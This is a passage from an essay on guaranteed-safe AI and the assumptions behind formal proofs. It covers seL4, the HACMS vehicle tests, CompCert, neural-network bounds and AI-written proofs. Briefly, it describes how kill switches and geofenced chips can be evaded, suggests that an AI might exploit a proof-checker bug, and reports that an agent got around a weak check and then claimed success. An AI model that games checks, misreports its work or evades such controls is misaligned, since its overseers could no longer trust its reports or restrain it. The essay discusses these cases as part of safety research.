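# Partial and conditional guarantees in guaranteed-safe AI: verified components, shields, monitors and wrong world models

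## What does a safety guarantee promise when it rests on assumptions?

Guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) is a family of approaches that aim to give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. Ideally the guarantee is a mathematical proof that the system will stay within stated limits; otherwise it is a reliable upper bound on the probability that the system will exceed them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name. David Dalrymple, one of the two lead authors, worked at the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, the British body that funds the Safeguarded AI programme.

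The paper argues that testing can reveal dangerous behaviour in an AI system, but that finding none puts no firm limit on how much remains. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation before its release, and users got around its safety precautions within a day. The paper instead proposes deriving a guarantee from three components that surround the AI. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its environment. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it does not.

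One of the paper's examples is a machine that synthesises DNA to order. The specification requires the machine to refuse sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen, the world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the verifier checks that the risk from each requested sequence stays below a set bound. The world model is necessary because a proof about the program alone can establish only which output follows from which input, and whether a molecule makes anybody ill depends on what happens after the output.

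### The definition, and how much of the world it covers

Formally, a GS AI system is a tuple $\langle \pi, m, \psi, V_\psi \rangle$ of a policy, a world model, a specification and a verifier, where $V_\psi(\pi, m)$ must fall in some permissible set, such as everything above 0.9999. The policy $\pi$ is the AI system's rule for acting, which maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. The world model $m$ maps a state of the world and an action to a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. The specification $\psi$ gives each pair of policy and world model a score $\psi(\pi, m)$ between 0 and 1, which could be the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier $V_\psi$ computes or estimates that score and may return a range.

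Dalrymple and colleagues add three requirements. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk. The verifier's guarantee should be quantitative. The world model should cover every potential future effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible.

The paper states that the model can meet the coverage requirement without being complete, and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. For example, a proof that a robot arm never strikes a worker can leave out the stock market. But somebody has to decide what is relevant before the system runs, and that decision can be wrong.

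The paper ranks approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no world model, only assumptions implicit in the training data and code. Level 1 uses a trained black-box simulator. At Level 2, a machine-learned system generates causal models, and people can test the system by checking whether it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature. Level 3 uses causal models that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 uses models formally proven to be faithful abstractions of the laws of physics. Level 5 also has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world and so doesn't depend on facts about this one. A proof that a sorting routine returns a sorted list could be of this kind.

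One system can mix levels. The paper suggests modelling a system's sensors at Level 5 while accepting something much weaker for its dealings with people, which nobody can model as rigorously. This matters for partial guarantees because a project can start with the parts of the world that people already know how to model.

### The form of a conditional guarantee

Whatever the level, the guarantees that result have a common form:

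*If assumptions $A$ hold of the environment, and the running component $C$ is the one that the proof describes, then property $P$ holds.*

If the model involves chance, the conclusion becomes "$P$ holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$", where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. This is a conditional guarantee. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as providing "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", so the guarantee is complete but applies only when the assumptions hold. It also says that the methods of the time could not give strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave.

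Software engineers used this structure long before AI safety researchers did. In the 1990s Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave distinguished the requirement, which concerns the world, from the specification, which a machine can be built to meet, and from the domain knowledge that connects the two. Zave even says in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering* that for requirements the environment is the only thing that matters. On a railway, for example, the requirement is that no train enters an occupied stretch of track, and the specification is that the signal turns red whenever the track sensor reads "occupied". A proof of the specification guarantees the requirement only if the sensor notices trains and drivers stop at red, and both of those conditions belong to $A$. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies this distinction to binding commitments between AI agents and adds two practical questions: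 what evidence supports the assumptions in a given deployment, and who takes responsibility if they fail.

### Soundness and precision

An assumption can be true without being exact, and much of the hope for useful world models rests on this. Suppose a model of some piece of equipment predicts only that its temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The model is correct whether the real temperature is 20, 41, or varies between the two, and it is enough to prove that the equipment meets a specification requiring a temperature below 60. A model that predicts exactly 37.2 degrees is far more informative, but it is false if the real temperature is 38, and a proof that relies on it may then guarantee nothing.

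A model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more, is a *sound overapproximation*. This is why the formal definition lets a world model return a set of distributions. If the true distribution is always in the set, then whatever the verifier establishes for every member also holds for the real system. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to handle human beings this way. The model lists a class of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must check the specification against all of them, so the model does not have to predict what anyone will do. A coarse model of a physical system passes the corresponding test if, for every step the real system can take from a real state, the model allows the result as described in its coarse terms.

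An imprecise model can be too weak to prove that a system meets its specification, though. If the specification requires less than 45 degrees, the "below 50" model cannot establish this, even if the equipment never exceeds 41. A model that allows any outcome is sound but cannot rule out any disaster. The builder of a world model therefore needs a set of possible outcomes wide enough to contain the truth and narrow enough to exclude harm. This seems feasible for a car's braking distance, but it is very doubtful that anyone can write down such a set for the ways a persuasive AI system might influence a person.

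### Four ways a proved system can fail to protect anyone

A conditional guarantee can fail to ensure safety in four ways: $A$ may be false, $C$ may differ from what the prover verified, $P$ may be the wrong property, or the proof checker may be faulty. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) also identifies four conditions that an accepted safety proof depends on, including a sound verifier and adequate mathematical definitions.

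A famous example of a false assumption is the false alarm of 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. The officers on duty had reasons to doubt the report, including that Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody retaliated. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) uses the case to argue that a correctness proof would not have helped. The warning system had no such proof, but one would have related the program to the designers' model, which left out the moon. Smith adds that simulations have the same limitation, since they run on the model too.

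*Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of assumptions behind security proofs. Some are about the deployment, and the operator can enforce them by configuring the system properly. Others are about what an attacker can do. The rest are about the domain itself, such as the assumption that hardware performs as its makers specify. Operators can do little about these domain assumptions, which sometimes fail. In "row-hammer" attacks, for example, memory cells change although no program has written to them.

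A test from April 2026 gives the clearest example of the gap between the verified $C$ and the running one. It examined lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, reports that an AI agent ran the library on more than 105 million malformed or random inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. The agent did find that a 156-byte file could crash the part that unpacks archives, for which nobody had written any theorems. It also found a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. This is a good result for verification, though it comes from only one library and about 19 hours of testing. However, users run the whole library, including the parts that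 were never proved correct.

A proof's *trusted base* is everything that the proof does not check but that must be right for it to apply to the real system. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, publish its trusted base. *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (for ARM processors), about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, hardware that works as the formal model predicts, and attached devices that do not overwrite the kernel's memory. Such a list is useful mainly because it is short enough for people to examine item by item.

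The wrong-property failure can occur even in a simple program. Smith imagines a program that should factor a number $C$ into two numbers $A$ and $B$, with the specification $A \times B = C$. The programmer proves that the program meets it, enters 14, expects 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The proof is still valid, because 1 × 14 = 14. If the programmer amends the specification to forbid the answer 1, the next version might return −1 and −14. For a safety specification, the stakes are higher and the intended property is much harder to write down because "harm", unlike factoring, has no agreed formula.

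The remaining assumption is that the checker is sound, meaning that every proof it accepts is a real proof. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* observes that this is itself a universal claim about a program, so one bad acceptance refutes it, but no finite number of good ones can confirm it. In July 2026, such a bad acceptance was found in Lean. Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that let a malicious program get the kernel, the small core that makes the final check on every proof, to accept a proof of "False", from which any statement follows. A repository with a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, had passed both Lean and a week-old version of an independent checker. The developers had a repair ready within an hour of the report, according to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*. They also noted that the bug could be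 reached only by sending a malformed definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the checks that ordinary users go through. An honest mathematician would be unlikely to trigger it by accident, but an AI system under strong pressure to produce proofs that pass might find it, so the quality of the checker arguably matters more for GS AI than it did for earlier uses of verification.

Still, the checker is probably the least of the four worries. The seL4 project advises readers who worry about its proof to worry instead about its assumptions on hardware and low-level code, because those are much more likely to cause trouble. Smith thought that computer systems fail most often because their models are inadequate.

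### Is a conditional guarantee worth having?

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification was impossible in principle, because a theorem concerns a mathematical object and a running program is a physical process. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that the same reasoning would count against physics, whose theorems are also about models. On this view, Fetzer's argument refutes only the claim that verification makes testing unnecessary. seL4's developers don't make that claim, and they still test unverified configurations of the kernel, its speed, and whether its interface is what they intended. Paulson does insist that every simplifying assumption must be answered somehow, though not necessarily with a proof.

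A formal guarantee narrows what people have to worry about. Murray and van Oorschot quote an earlier formulation that it "concentrates" the remaining doubt on the assumptions. In seL4's case, the proof meant that an attacker or an auditor no longer had to look at 7,500 lines of C code. Dalrymple and colleagues defend world models on related grounds. They argue that any strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be mistaken, and that a world model at least puts them where others can see and dispute them. That seems right, but it shows only that GS AI shares this kind of weakness with its rivals. Each guarantee still has to be examined for how many assumptions it needs and how believable they are.

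### Proving less

Nobody has a model of the whole relevant world, so anyone who wants a guarantee today has to prove less than guaranteed-safe AI aims for. They can narrow three things.

One can prove something strong about a single component, such as the seL4 kernel, without proving anything about the rest of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues expect "quick partial successes" of this sort, and mention verified sensors, remote kill switches and hardware that works only in permitted locations.

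One option is to narrow the property to a single hazard and leave the AI as large and opaque as before. A *shield* guards against that hazard by blocking or replacing actions that could lead out of a region proved safe. For example, a shield that keeps a car from hitting the vehicle in front needs a model of distances, speeds and brakes. The model can leave out traffic lights, but the shield then won't stop the car from running a red light.

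A guarantee can also cover a narrower environment and promise a lot under stated conditions. In the position paper's example, a self-driving car obeys a full rulebook in specified scenarios and only a smaller core of rules outside them. It has a backup system whose world model assumes less. Monitors check while the car is driving whether the assumptions still hold.

Actual results often narrow more than one of these at once. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves a property of the software boundary around an AI agent and treats the agent as a source of arbitrary actions, so the proof holds whatever the agent is trying to do. Its one explicit assumption about the outside is that events in the model of the boundary correspond to the deployed system's real effects. Narrower claims tend to need fewer assumptions, but they are usually further from "this AI will do no harm".

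In practice $A$ is a long list of assumptions, and some fail while the rest hold. A statement of the form "if $A$, then $P$" guarantees nothing once any part of $A$ is false. Murray and van Oorschot call proofs brittle for this reason, and give the seL4 kernel as an example. Its theorem on information leaks assumes that the operator has switched off device interrupts, the signals hardware sends to get the processor's attention. Many users need interrupts and care only that programs cannot read each other's memory. The kernel very likely still ensures this, and one would expect to be able to extract a weaker theorem from the published one, but nobody had proved it at the time of their paper. For some kinds of error there is a formula for how much of a guarantee remains, such as the bound $(1 - \varepsilon)^n$ for a model that is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps;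 for others there is nothing comparable. The question for the whole subject is therefore what a verified component, a shield or a guarantee under stated conditions is worth now, and how much of that value remains when $A$ is partly false.

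## What can be proved about a component without modelling the world around it?

Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish a system's outputs from the outcomes of those outputs. Today, people can prove properties only of the outputs without a world model.

Anyone who has the program of an electronic door lock can try to prove that the lock opens only if someone enters a stored code, because this claim is about inputs and outputs. The claim that only employees enter the building is about outcomes. It becomes false when an employee holds the door open for a stranger, which no change to the program can prevent.

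Some requirements on AI systems can be checked with little or no model of the world, while others depend on outcomes in it. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a language model that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires both programs to compute the same results, so the world model has to cover only the permitted inputs and the powers of a possible attacker. A requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice concerns outcomes, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. A few lines of ordinary code can enforce a requirement that the chatbot never print a telephone number from a fixed list.

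Other components are hard to prove correct because their correct behaviour is hard to define formally. Pedestrian-detection software, for example, takes in an array of pixels and outputs a label, but nobody can write down formally which arrays show a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues note that it can be easier to formalise safety for the whole car than for its object detector. The best candidates for proof without a world model are therefore components whose correct behaviour people can describe completely, such as operating-system kernels and compilers.

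### What the seL4 proof establishes

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and decides which program may use which memory. seL4 is a deliberately small kernel, with about 10,000 lines of C. Its proof starts from an abstract specification, a mathematical description of what each kernel operation should do. For sending a message, it specifies which programs may send to which others and what changes when a message arrives, but not how the kernel stores this information. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang et al., 2026) describes how refinement proofs connect both this specification and a more detailed, executable one to the C code. For some types of processor, the proofs extend to the machine code.

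One layer *refines* another if everything the lower layer can do is something the upper layer allows. To prove this, the verifiers define which detailed states correspond to which abstract states. They then show that whenever the lower layer takes a step, the upper layer has a matching step, and that the two end up in corresponding states again. If the layers also start in corresponding states, it follows by induction that they correspond after any number of steps. With $B(X)$ for the set of behaviours of layer $X$, the result is

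$$B(\text{machine code}) \subseteq B(\text{C code}) \subseteq B(\text{specification}).$$

The specification is a sound overapproximation of the code, so any property that holds for every behaviour in the specification also holds for every behaviour of the running code. The specification allows no buffer overflows or null-pointer errors, which attackers often exploit, so the proof rules them out.

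All this shows only that the kernel does what its specification describes, which would be little comfort if the specification let any program read any other's memory. The developers therefore proved security theorems as well. Suppose that a camera program may send messages to a flight program and has no other rights over it. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, explain what the theorems imply for a system like this:

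- Authority confinement means that the camera program will never gain more rights than the access policy gives it, however the system develops.
- Integrity means that, whatever the camera program does, it can change nothing in the flight program except its message buffer and the state of the thread that receives messages.
- Confidentiality means that neither program can learn about the other without permission. The proof does not cover timing, so a program might still infer something from how long operations take.

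These theorems hold only if the system is configured correctly. Confidentiality, for instance, holds only between domains that the kernel's scheduler keeps apart, not between every pair of threads. A realistic system contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and permissions, and one wrong permission could let an attacker through. The developers built a tool that generates the configuration from a diagram of components and proves that the permissions match the diagram.

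Some of the assumptions behind the proof cannot be checked by careful reading alone. Ensuring that attached devices will not overwrite the kernel also requires verifying the drivers of any devices that write to memory directly. The proof's treatment of virtual memory, which keeps programs out of each other's memory, is weaker than the rest. seL4's developers had to work out which conditions the kernel must satisfy for memory to behave normally while it runs. They proved that the kernel satisfies those conditions, but the proof checker could not check whether the list was complete.

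The kernel's record suggests that seL4's developers drew the boundary of the proof in the right place. They report no functional-correctness defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since they completed the proof in 2009. In the same period they found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, including the boot code, and in their assumptions about hardware. This is the project's own account, but the code and proofs are public, and outside researchers had an incentive to report any counterexample.

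The proof does not cover the programs that run on the kernel. A drone's flight software could run on seL4, perfectly isolated from other programs, and still fly the drone into a wall. But the kernel does give a reason to believe that a fault in one program will not spread to another except through permitted channels. DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested how useful that protection is.

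### HACMS: a verified core in a hostile vehicle

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, HACMS, rebuilt the software of several vehicles and hired professional attackers to break into them. The vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the attackers, known as the Red Team, had full knowledge of the design and all the source code, but no physical access. The programme assumed that the hardware was correct.

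The Red Team first spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. They ordered the quadcopter to ignore its operator while it was flying, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. They also gained enough access to the helicopter's systems that they could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked.

Three phases of 18 months each followed. In Phase 1, engineers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a restricted language that excludes memory errors by design, and produced about 80,000 lines of what the programme called high-assurance code. They proved that the vehicle was free of memory errors and would drop any malformed or unauthenticated message. They also proved that the motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that reached the vehicle. This proof covers only messages that arrive, so an enemy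 could still jam the radio. The Red Team had another six weeks with full access to the source code and failed to get in.

Phase 2 introduced seL4 and a much harder test. The engineers split the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions, one for the verified security-critical code and one for an ordinary Linux system running camera software, and set up the helicopter in a similar way. This time they gave the Red Team root access to the Linux partition, so it could run any code there with full administrator rights. In six weeks the Red Team could not break out of the partition or disturb the rest of the vehicle. It also attacked the quadcopter from inside during flight. The attack completely disabled the camera software, but everything the quadcopter needed to fly kept working.

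By the end of Phase 3, both vehicles had a geofence, a monitor that overrides all other commands if the vehicle is about to leave a permitted area. In February 2017, the helicopter flew a mission in Arizona while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The safety pilot on board never had to touch the controls. In 2021, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON convention to steal the quadcopter, and according to seL4's developers, they also failed.

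It would be easy to conclude that DARPA had a verified helicopter, but most of the helicopter's software had no full correctness proof. Klein and colleagues are candid about which parts had what:

| Part of the helicopter's mission system | Assurance |
|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | Full correctness and security proofs |
| Program that sets up the kernel's permissions | Proof for a precise model of the program, not for its code |
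| Communication, cryptography, mission manager | Written in Ivory: no memory errors, but no proof of correct behaviour |
| Network software | Ordinary C, carefully written |
| Camera software and its Linux system | None; the designers expected it to have vulnerabilities |

The design makes the components with weak guarantees tolerable. An attacker who takes over the network software can only alter or inject packets, which the cryptography component will reject. An attacker who takes over the camera can send false data to the mission manager, which validates what it receives. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they argued only informally from the theorems to the security of the whole vehicle.

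One team's failure to break in within six weeks proves little by itself. The comparison with the baseline is much better evidence, because attackers with the same time and access had broken into every vehicle before the rebuild. The comparison supports a claim about intrusion. This result didn't require a model of trees, and nobody proved that the helicopter would avoid them.

The kernel took the most work. Fisher and colleagues report that its team spent two person-years on design and implementation, 11 on the proof and nine on improving the tools. Others could then use the kernel without repeating that work. Boeing's engineers, who were not verification experts, did most of the rebuilding on the helicopter, and Klein and colleagues say that developers can now build such systems for less than the cost of traditional testing.

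### Where CompCert's bugs were

Compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code, provide a cleaner experiment, because researchers have tested a verified compiler against unverified ones. Xavier Leroy of the French institute INRIA wrote CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, and proved that the code it generates behaves as the source program does. The proof relates two pieces of text, so it needs definitions of what C and the processor's instructions mean, but no model of what the compiled program will be used for. Fisher and colleagues put the size of the compiler and its proof at 42,000 lines and the effort at three person-years. They suggest that it took less effort than seL4 partly because its specification is short and partly because a compiler consists of separate passes that can be verified one at a time.

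Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Csmith avoids programs whose meaning the C standard leaves open, so each test has only one correct output. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. A compiler whose output differed from the majority was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently generated wrong code for valid programs.

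CompCert 1.6 miscompiled a function that returns the value of `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the function should return 1, but CompCert's code returned 0. Researchers found six bugs of this sort, all in the front end, which reads the source program and which Leroy had not verified. Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. The model did not limit the size of a number that has to fit into 16 bits, so CompCert could generate an instruction that does not exist, which the assembler then rejected. The researchers also found a handful of crashes.

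Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in the verified middle of the compiler, where CompCert optimises the program. Of the 79 bugs they reported in GCC, a widely used free compiler, 49 were in the middle end, as were 75 of the 202 they reported in LLVM, another compiler. By early 2011, after CompCert's front-end bugs had been fixed, they had tested a development version for about six years of processor time without finding any wrong code. Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, recursion or dynamic memory, so the test did not cover programs that use them. Still, they had designed Csmith to find middle-end bugs.

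Leroy then extended the proof to cover some of the conversions that had gone wrong. I think the most useful feature of a component proof in practice is its list of exclusions, because the bugs turn up in places that somebody had already marked as unproved.

### Bounds on a neural network's outputs

One can also prove things about neural networks, the components that matter most for AI, without a world model. The usual task is to find limits that the outputs never exceed for any input in a given set, including inputs nobody has tested.

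Take a tiny network that sets the speed of a fan from the temperatures at the two ends of a room. The readings $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1. The network has two hidden units and adds them up:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

Suppose the speed $y$ must never exceed 1.5. The simplest method passes intervals through the network instead of numbers. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, so $h_1$ lies in $[0, 1]$. The same holds for $h_2$, so $y$ lies in $[0, 2]$. This bound is correct and covers infinitely many inputs in a few operations, but it is too loose to prove the specification, because the calculation allows $h_1$ and $h_2$ to both be 1 at once, although one of them is always 0.

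Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If $x_1 \geq x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y$ is at most 1. If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $y$ is again at most 1, so the network meets its specification. But each hidden unit of this kind may double the number of cases, so a network with 1,000 of them could have $2^{1000}$ cases, a number with more than 300 digits. Practical tools track how units depend on each other and split only where the bounds are too loose, but the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

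Scale remains a problem in 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that the British programme published that May, Nora Ammann warns that finding a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. She proposes training a second mathematical object, a certificate, whose existence implies the property and which is far easier to check than to find. Large language models present a further obstacle because nobody has a formal description of the acceptable answers.

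Even a perfect bound covers only the component's output. The calculation above shows that the fan never gets a speed above 1, but not whether the room stays cool, because that also depends on the room. Similarly, one can prove that an image classifier keeps its label when each pixel changes slightly, but the original label may be wrong.

### Locks, synthesisers and chips

Dalrymple and colleagues expect quick successes that need no complex specification or world model. Besides the location-locked hardware and remote kill switches already mentioned, these include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that works only for a limited time. They cite a 2023 paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for the details. The core input-output behaviour of each of these systems looks provable with existing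 methods, but each also depends heavily on one assumption about the world.

The login is secure only if the right people alone have the credentials. A proof can show that the machine never grants access without a valid password or key, but a stolen key also meets that specification. The HACMS engineers similarly had to assume that an attacker could not guess the cryptographic keys.

The DNA synthesiser's safety depends almost entirely on its list of forbidden sequences. Checking an order against the list is a string comparison, which one could verify as thoroughly as any other small program. But a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed will pass. Harmless-looking fragments that a customer can join afterwards will also pass, unless the specification covers them. The more ambitious synthesiser described earlier can do without a list only because it has a model of disease.

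A proof can show that a geofenced chip stops when its position reading falls outside the permitted area, so the geofence relies on nobody being able to feed the chip a false position. A time-limited chip relies on its clock in the same way. A remote off-switch depends on the signal getting through, the same gap that jamming left in the quadcopter's guarantee. A designer can close this gap by making the chip stop unless it regularly receives permission to continue, but then a lost connection also shuts down legitimate work. None of these devices restrains an AI system that has been copied to ordinary chips.

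All of them also assume that an owner with tools and patience cannot alter the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have already broken some formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose building systems from simple "provably compliant" parts, such as sensors, memory and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and a protocol that reveals tampering. A sensor might erase its secret keys as soon as someone opens it, so that nobody can use it to pass off false readings as genuine. This is much more ambitious than verifying the software. It requires a model of every way someone might interfere with a physical object, and therefore a good part of the world model.

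### What AI has done to the cost

Until recently, the main objection to verifying components was the work it took. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, published in July 2026, identifies hand-written proofs as the main reason verified software is rare.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) tests the deliberately crude approach of giving a general-purpose coding agent a whole lemma to prove by any method. As late as March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) presented a representative seL4 theorem that language models could not prove, even after several rounds of feedback from the proof checker.

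By the autumn, agents were proving whole systems. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They needed 102 days from the bare idea to the finished theorem, including the time to build the framework for the proof. Fisher and colleagues supply the older figures for comparison:

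| Software | Code | Proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 10,000 lines | 480,000 lines | 11 person-years for the proof |
| CertiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 lines | 18,500 lines | 1 person-year |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 lines, code and proof together | | 3 person-years |
| xv6 kernel, with AI agents | 6,657 lines | 1.6 million lines | 102 days |

The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for each line of code, compared with 48 for seL4. A program checks the proof, so people do not have to read it, and its length is no longer the serious drawback it would once have been.

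The two kernel proofs cover different things. Kaashoek and Zeldovich worked directly on the compiled kernel and a detailed model of the processor, so their theorem includes the boot code, the assembly code and the handling of virtual memory, all of which seL4's developers list among their assumptions or weaker points. It also covers several processor cores running at once and power failures at any moment. Unlike seL4's confidentiality theorem, it does not establish that one process cannot leak data to another. It also does not guarantee that the system ever responds. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the theorem limits what may appear on the screen, but a kernel that printed nothing would still satisfy it. The researchers ran the system to check that it does print something.

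They also verified existing code whose programmers had not planned for a proof, which Fisher and colleagues had advised against in 2017. In the process they found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official formal model of the RISC-V processor, on which the proof depends.

A result from October 2026 covers more software than the seL4 proof but proves less about it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The total length of the proofs is in the title of Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), and it averages almost 1.5 million lines per library. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually tests open-source software with random inputs, so they had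 already been tested more than most. Security properties are weaker than the full correctness proved for seL4, but they are what matters for keeping attackers out.

Counting lines or theorems can mislead, though. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build verified software in Lean, gives credit only if the agent proves every specification in a project. Easy specifications would inflate a partial score, and the code may violate the one that remains unproved.

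Kaashoek and Zeldovich still had to design the overall plan and many of the intermediate specifications, and they wrote the agents instructions about three times as long as their paper. A proof checker cannot catch mistakes at this level. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an agent writing software for SSH, the standard protocol for secure remote login, swapped two fields in the calculation of the encryption keys. The prover accepted every proof and the connection opened normally, but the first encrypted packet failed when the software exchanged data with OpenSSH, the most widely used implementation. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. Ammann expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and her programme is funding tools that help people examine them.

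## When do guarantees about parts add up to a guarantee about the whole?

The HACMS engineers argued only informally from their proved components to the security of the whole helicopter. Assume-guarantee reasoning is a formal method for this step. It gives each component a *contract* $(A, G)$, where $A$ is an assumption about the component's surroundings and $G$ is a guarantee about its behaviour. A component meets its contract if $G$ holds whenever $A$ does.

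Suppose that a system has $n$ components with contracts $(A_i, G_i)$, and that engineers have verified each component separately. To show that the whole system meets a contract $(A, G)$, where $A$ now concerns the outside world, they must check two more things:

$$A \wedge \bigwedge_{j \neq i} G_j \Rightarrow A_i \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad\qquad A \wedge G_1 \wedge \dots \wedge G_n \Rightarrow G.$$

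Each component's assumption must follow from the other components' guarantees and the assumptions about the outside world. The guarantee for the whole must follow from all the components' guarantees and those same outside assumptions. These two conditions are enough as long as the components do not depend on each other in a circle. Neither condition depends on how a component works inside, so an engineer can replace one component with another that meets the same contract and keep the rest of the proof.

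### A car that brakes in time

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for combining proofs, tests and assumptions about components, and illustrates it with an automatic emergency brake. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a car drives at up to 20 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle, and its sensor measures the distance ten times a second.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
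|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The vehicle ahead is wide enough and the air is clear | Each reading is within 2 m of the true distance |
| Controller | Readings are within 2 m of the true distance | It orders full braking while the true distance is still above 36 m |
| Brakes | They receive an order for full braking, and the road is dry | The car slows by at least 6 m/s every second until it stops |

The controller's program triggers full braking as soon as a reading is 40 metres or less. If the reading before that was above 40 metres, the true distance was above 38. The car covers at most 2 metres between readings, so it is still more than 36 metres away when braking is triggered. From 20 metres per second, the car takes at most $20^2 / (2 \times 6) \approx 33.3$ metres to stop, so it stops with more than 2.6 metres to spare.

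The sensor's guarantee satisfies the controller's assumption, and the controller's guarantee satisfies the brakes' assumption that they will receive a command. The other assumptions remain unproved: the air is clear, the road is dry, the vehicle ahead is wide and stationary, the car is travelling at no more than 20 metres per second, and the first reading comes while the obstacle is more than 36 metres away. The proof therefore does not cover a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead.

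The evidence for the three contracts differs too. Vin and colleagues point out that engineers may be able to prove the controller's contract, because it does not depend on the environment, and can measure the braking force in separate tests. Perception is harder, because each of the car's three sensors has limits. The radar is reliable if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, the laser is reliable without rain or snow, and the camera uses a machine-learned detector that nobody guarantees. The system uses the median of the three readings. The median of three numbers never falls outside the range of any two of them, so if the radar and the laser are both accurate, the result is accurate whatever the camera reports. The engineers can prove this case from the manufacturers' guarantees and spend their testing budget on narrow vehicles and bad weather. Vin and colleagues report that this gave a stronger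 guarantee than testing the whole system with the same computing budget. Engineers also do not have to test everything again after retraining the camera's detector.

Two components' contracts can match as written even though their designers meant different things by the same term. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are insufficient if the interface between two components changes the meaning of what passes through it. Suppose the sensor measures distance from its own position, three metres behind the front bumper, while the controller's designers meant distance from the bumper. Both components meet their contracts as their own designers understood them, but the controller overestimates the distance by three metres, which is more than the 2.6-metre margin.

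### Circular assumptions

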